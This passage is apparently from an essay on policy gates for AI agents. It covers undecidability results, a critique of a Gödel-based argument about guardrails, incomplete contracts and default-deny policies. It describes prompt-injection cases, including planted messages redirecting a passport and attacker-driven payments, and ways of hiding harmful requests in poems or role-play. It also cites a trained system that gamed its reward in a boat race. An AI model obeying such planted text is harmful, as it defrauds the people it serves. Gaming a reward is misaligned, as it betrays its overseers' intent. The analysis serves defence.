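Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given sound rulebook fails to certify. The program uses a copy of the rulebook's checker to search for a certificate for itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, which means the search goes on forever, the safe stays closed, and the program is safe.

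If the checker is *n* bits long, this program is about *n* bits long, plus a fixed number of bits for the search. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each needed fewer than 950 additional characters. Adding the missed program to the rulebook creates a new rulebook that misses a different program.

The result is exact, but it may have little practical effect on a company. The missed program does no useful work, and anyone who trusts the rulebook can see that the program is safe. The theorem guarantees that infinitely many programs are missed, but it doesn't show that anyone needs any of them.

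If no script may run for more than *T* steps, a checker can always find the right answer by running the script for *T* steps in isolation. It cannot always find the answer much faster, because a script can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such a script opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and stops if it is "unsafe", so any verdict that arrives early enough for the script to act on it is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against scripts built to defeat them. Only the checker that ran the script for the full time was right, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit.

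For the scripts that are hardest to check, then, a check that is always right takes about as much computation as running the script in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. A company that has such a sandbox gains little by also requiring such a check beforehand. Rex blocks forbidden operations as the script runs instead of requiring a perfect check first.

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

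Programs that ask the checker about themselves are unusual, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Running each program for a short time and approving it if nothing happened caught nearly all of the unsafe ones. Among the longest programs, the test missed these shares of the unsafe ones:

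| Length of the test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two programs and a test of 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. However, random instructions are a poor model of the scripts an agent writes. An agent that reads hostile text may also write a script that an attacker designed, and the attacker can easily make it wait 129 steps, which is longer than the test runs.

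Making the test longer never removed one kind of error. For the rule about secrets, between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs failed every test of 64 steps or more. Pérez-Acle examined the failures in two of the longest tests and found that every failing program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead of the other when the test compared them.

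### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A company does not need a verdict on every possible program. It needs to admit the programs its work requires and refuse the unsafe ones. Let *O* be the programs that the gatekeeper must admit and *P* all the safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a decision and meet both requirements exactly when there is a set *A*, with an algorithm that decides membership, such that

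*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

If the assistant only needs scripts that add up spreadsheet columns, *A* could be the scripts that follow a fixed template, with a file name and a column filled in. A simple check of the text recognises these scripts, and the policy doesn't need to determine whether any other script is safe. Linux uses a more permissive version of this approach for small programs that extend the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

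How many safe programs a simple list rejects depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle classified every possible program with three, four or five internal states in a miniature setting. A list that admits only programs without any instruction to open the safe never admits an unsafe program. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five, because more of the larger programs contain the instruction without ever reaching it.

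*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes a way to allow more actions. The agent, or a separate theorem prover, supplies a proof with each tool call, and a small checker called the Airlock verifies it before the call runs. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it is easy. The paper argues that an ordinary policy engine can enforce only rules simple enough to decide immediately, whereas the Airlock can enforce any precise statement. The difference could matter for a script that must never contact an outside server, because the agent can submit a proof with the script. It matters little for constraints 1 and 2, where one comparison is enough to check each payment. The method moves the difficult search to the agent, but the theorem still applies because safe actions without an acceptable proof do not run.

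The puzzle argument therefore applies to the office assistant only when the gate must evaluate a script before it runs. A request to pay Marlow Print $320 has only two arguments, the payee and the amount, and the policy can check both without analyzing a program.

### From Gödel to guardrails

The argument that has received the most official attention comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms that an algorithm can list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, can prove every true statement about numbers. NIST quoted Vassilev in a 9 June release as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

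The formal result is narrower than the claim, which seems to cover attribute-based policies because Vassilev lists policy engines such as Open Policy Agent among the guardrails. In the preprint, Vassilev considers a policy Π and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a truth that it accepts with no proof.

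The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt that the policy blocks and *n* is a number.

1. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify such a truth. A search program could then go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output the prompt in question.
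3. The search program has to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length. If *n* is large, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. It would therefore be a short program that outputs a prompt with no short program, which is a contradiction.

So for a large enough *n*, the checker cannot verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the AI system release forbidden information.

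That conclusion does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter does not need to know this length to block a request for bomb-making instructions. The prompts in the proof also come from a set that Vassilev defines as those the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so none of them gets through. The proof even assumes that a fixed program can recognise the members of this set, because its search program has to go through them.

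Suppose a chatbot accepts only the prompt "show today's calendar" and blocks everything else. The theorem as stated applies to this policy because it blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no adversarial prompt gets past it.

A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Its proof has a further problem in one of its two cases, where short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about length is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker accepts a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify. More simply, Gödel's theorem is not the obstacle here because, with finitely many prompts, a finite table could list the right answer for each one. Vassilev points out that nobody could build a table that large, but that is a practical limit.

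Vassilev may still be right about filters. The paper describes many ways to hide a harmful request, such as putting it in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters, and cites a public competition in which attacks on agents almost always succeeded. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no efficient filter can separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

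The practical advice in the NIST release does not depend on the theorem either. The release recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. An attribute-based policy on payments limits the damage. If an attacker finds a prompt that gives complete control over what the assistant's model produces, the attacker can make it request a $600 payment, but a policy with a $500 limit will still block the payment, however the prompt is worded. The attacker can still make payments within the limits, so the company should choose limits it could afford to have an attacker use up.

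### Situations that nobody foresaw

An older argument from economics needs no theorem about computation and is harder to answer. Economists call a contract complete if it says what should happen in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review the reasons why people almost never write one:

- They don't think of every situation.
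- Working out and drafting more terms costs more than it seems worth.
- A court could not observe or verify some of the facts that matter.
- They expect to know more later, and leave the question for a renegotiation or a judge.

Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to the reward functions that developers use to train AI systems. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat race, and instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle the targets that gave points.

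The same reasons apply to a policy on tool calls. The company may permit payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers without considering that one might invoice it for leaflets that arrived soaked. It may know that some invoices are inflated but have no attribute that identifies them. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which studies agents that operate their users' online accounts, argues that contracts cannot fully settle in advance how an agent may use an account, because platforms redesign their interfaces, agents become more capable, new security flaws appear, and regulators change what they expect.

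Changing the form of the rules helps with part of this. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* argues that whoever writes a policy on actions must anticipate every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. For a self-driving car, it is easy to prohibit crashes but hard to list every circumstance in which braking would cause one. The paper therefore has people state what must remain true and has the agent prove that each action keeps it true.

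People can forget things at that level too. In the paper's main example, a family hires an agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. When a planted message tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks it. But the contract sets no condition on location, so a well-rated hotel two hours from anything the family wants to see would satisfy it. The paper concedes that enforcement cannot correct a mistake in the agreement itself.

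Human contracts work despite their gaps because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise, law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a judge can decide that a contract to buy peas was never meant to make the buyer pay for rotten ones. A gate applies only its written policy, so someone must decide in advance what it does when the policy does not cover a case.

### Bounding an agent without predicting it

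Default deny is the simplest such decision: the gate refuses whatever no rule permits. Let *A* be the set of actions that the policy permits. The gate carries out an action only if it belongs to *A*, so every action that takes effect belongs to *A*. If every action in *A* complies with the constraint, so does every run. (For a constraint that depends on earlier actions, *A* changes with the session state.)

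This argument has no premise about the agent. An email can contain any text, so the assistant can propose infinitely many different calls, but a three-line rule decides all of them, just as the definition of "even" covers infinitely many numbers. Nobody has to know the model's weights, hidden reasoning or plans. If the supplier replaces the model, constraint 1 still holds under the same policy, although the new model may run into the limit more often. The guarantee in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* likewise covers every agent, including a malicious one, because its assumptions concern only the tools, the contract and the checker.

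Default deny limits the harm from incomplete rules, at a price. Suppose one version of the company's policy forbids payments above $500 and allows everything else. Another permits only payments of up to $500 to suppliers on an approved list, along with reading files and the calendar. The table compares them on four requests:

| The assistant proposes to | The company would want | Default allow | Default deny |
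|---|---|---|---|
| pay Marlow Print's $320 invoice | permit | permit | permit |
| pay a new florist $60 for a colleague's farewell | permit | permit | deny |
| give an outsider access to the company's bank records, using a tool installed last week | deny | permit | deny |
| pay Marlow Print's $320 invoice, which a colleague paid by cheque yesterday | deny | permit | permit |

The drawback is in the second row, where the policy refuses useful actions that nobody thought to permit. This matters because an agent is most valuable for jobs that nobody planned in detail. The loss of useful work can be large, as it was under the strictest FORGE policy in AgentDojo, and it tends to grow as the work becomes more varied. An assistant that only pays the same 40 suppliers will rarely be refused, while one that organises events will be refused every day.

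When a policy refuses an action, the agent can still ask a person to approve it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that people authorise by approving rules instead of individual actions. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. When the system has to estimate whether an action is inside, it needs more confidence for more severe actions. In the florist example, the agent would ask a manager about the $60, and the manager could approve the payment and perhaps add the florist to the list. A person then plays the role of the judge who completes a contract, which works best if the questions stay rare.

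### When hidden or changing facts matter

Neither default deny nor the envelope helps with the last row of the table. The payment to Marlow Print is well within the policy's limits, and the request contains no sign of a problem. Default deny protects a company from actions that nobody foresaw, but it still allows a familiar action when circumstances make that action wrong.

The policy fails there because its attributes don't show whether a colleague has already paid the invoice, so the decision is the same either way. The company can record cheques in the system that supplies the attributes, send all payments to a person for approval, or accept an occasional duplicate payment.

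The same test shows when an agent's hidden state matters. It is irrelevant to the $500 limit, because a $600 payment is forbidden whether the model is following instructions, making a mistake or under an attacker's control. The hidden state matters if the company wants to permit a payment that the user requested but refuse an identical one that came from instructions planted in an invoice. The policy then needs evidence of where the request came from, such as FORGE's dependency graph. A rule that the assistant must never intend to deceive anyone would require a fact about the model itself that no tool call contains.

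Facts can also change after someone has written the policy. A new tool poses little danger under default deny, because the gate blocks it until somebody writes a rule for it. An old tool that acquires a new function is more dangerous. Suppose an update to the payment tool adds an optional field, `repeat = monthly`. The policy still compares only the amount with 500, so it permits a call that pays Marlow Print $500 every month. The company can extend default deny to fields, so that the gate refuses any call containing a field the policy doesn't list. The first monthly payment would then fail, and someone would have to decide how the limit applies to repeating payments.
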